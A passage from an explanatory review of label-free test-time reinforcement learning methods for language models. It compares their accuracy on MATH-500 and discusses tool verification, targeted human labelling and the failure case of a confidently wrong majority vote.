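Wang and colleagues compared Self-Harmony with majority voting and Co-rewarding-I, giving each method the same total number of samples. For Co-rewarding-I, they replaced Qwen3-32B with a rewording model the same size as the model being trained. The table shows percent accuracy on MATH-500.

| Model | Untrained | Majority vote | Co-rewarding-I | Self-Harmony |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
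| Qwen3-1.7B | 42.7 | 64.6 | 64.7 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.2 | 75.8 | 76.5 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.8 | 79.0 | 78.9 | 80.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.8 | 46.4 | 55.2 | 55.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.5 | 46.7 | 48.0 | 50.4 |

Such comparisons do not carry over from one paper to another. With Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, ordinary TTRL scored 46.4% in the Self-Harmony experiments, 52.1% in the TTRL-Guard experiments and 57.4% in the PC-Dr.DPO experiments. That 11-point range is wider than most of the gains these methods report. Even the ranking can reverse. Co-rewarding-I scored 8.8 points higher than TTRL in the Self-Harmony experiments but 8.1 points lower in the PC-Dr.DPO experiments. Different training settings probably explain much of this variation.

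### Evidence from outside the vote

An outside check can add information that the model's own answers don't contain. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses an external tool to check solutions during training. In mathematics, the tool can be a program that repeats a calculation or tests whether an answer satisfies the conditions in the question.

Suppose a solution that passes such a check counts as three votes instead of one on the 7–5–4 question. If four of the five solutions ending in 84 pass and only one of the seven ending in 72 does, 84 wins by 13 votes to 9. Each correct sample then has an advantage of +1.48, the same as with the gold label.

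Running code catches arithmetic errors more reliably than errors in understanding. In the earlier cyclist problem, a program that repeats PaLM-540B's subtraction of 20 from 60 returns 40 and confirms the wrong answer. A better check would reconstruct the trip from the question and test the answer against both stops, but a model that misread the question may repeat the mistake in the check.

CoVerRL trains a verifier alongside the model that writes the solutions. If such a verifier changed the label to 84, the correct samples would get the same +1.48. In the TTRL-Guard experiments, CoVerRL outperformed TTRL by 3.5 points for Llama-3.2-3B, 1.0 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.4 for Qwen3-4B. Without gold labels, a verifier has no independent source of right answers, so it can learn to approve the majority's mistakes. A verifier trained on gold labels from similar questions would avoid part of this problem,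 but someone has to provide those labels.

People could also label a small number of problems, and those with split votes are an efficient place to start. In the earlier invented dataset of 1,000 problems, the top answer had less than half the votes on 360 problems and was wrong on 236 of them. Labelling 100 of these 360 would correct about 66 errors, compared with about 30 if the 100 were chosen at random from the whole dataset and 10 if they came from the other 640, where agreement was stronger. Labelling all 360 would raise label accuracy from 70% to about 94%.

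The gap between the top two answers is a better guide than vote share alone. If 16 votes split 7–5–4 and a person identifies the second answer as correct, the model has five correct samples to learn from. If all 16 answers are different, the correct one may not be among them, and then reinforcement learning has no correct sample to reinforce, even with a gold label. A person who reads the question may also notice that it is faulty.

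Human labels on some questions can improve a model's answers to others. Arazo and colleagues found that mixing some labelled examples into every batch helped their image classifiers. Language models might benefit in the same way, since they would be rewarded for correctness on the labelled questions and for agreement on the rest.

### A confident majority that is wrong

Most of these methods treat disagreement as a sign of error, so they offer little protection when the model is consistently wrong. Suppose the correct answer is 84, but 15 of 16 samples give 72 and only one gives 84, and rewording the question doesn't change this. The table shows the advantage each method assigns to the correct sample, leaving out SCRL's small entropy term.

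| Method | Advantage of the correct sample |
| --- | --- |
| TTRL | −3.87 |
| TTRL-Guard | −3.87 at first, then −3.29 for up to five steps |
| SCRL | −3.87 |
| RESTRAIN, with weights proportional to votes | −3.39 |
| Self-Harmony | −3.87 |

TTRL-Guard gives 84 no minority reward because 84 has less than a quarter of the votes. The majority answer has never changed, so TTRL-Guard does not skip the question and only applies a 15% cut for questions that have always had a strong majority. PC-Dr.DPO treats the high vote share as a sign of a stable label and reduces the update very little. Once the vote is unanimous, PC-Dr.DPO stores the wrong solutions. SCOPE would choose 84 only if the single correct solution had more than 15 times the average confidence of the others.

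SR-TTRL could still choose 84, because it ignores the number of votes, but a model that makes the same mistake 15 times is likely to find the wrong answer plausible. A tool can help if its check does not depend on how the model reads the question. A human label would give the correct sample an advantage of +3.87, but a trainer who labels only the most divided questions would never select this one. Also checking a random sample of high-agreement questions would at least show how common such errors are.

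If all 16 samples are wrong, as in more than half of the wrong majorities that Ma and Zhang examined, even a gold label produces no reward-driven update. To learn from such a question, the model would need more attempts, a worked solution for fine-tuning, or enough progress on other questions to start producing the correct answer.
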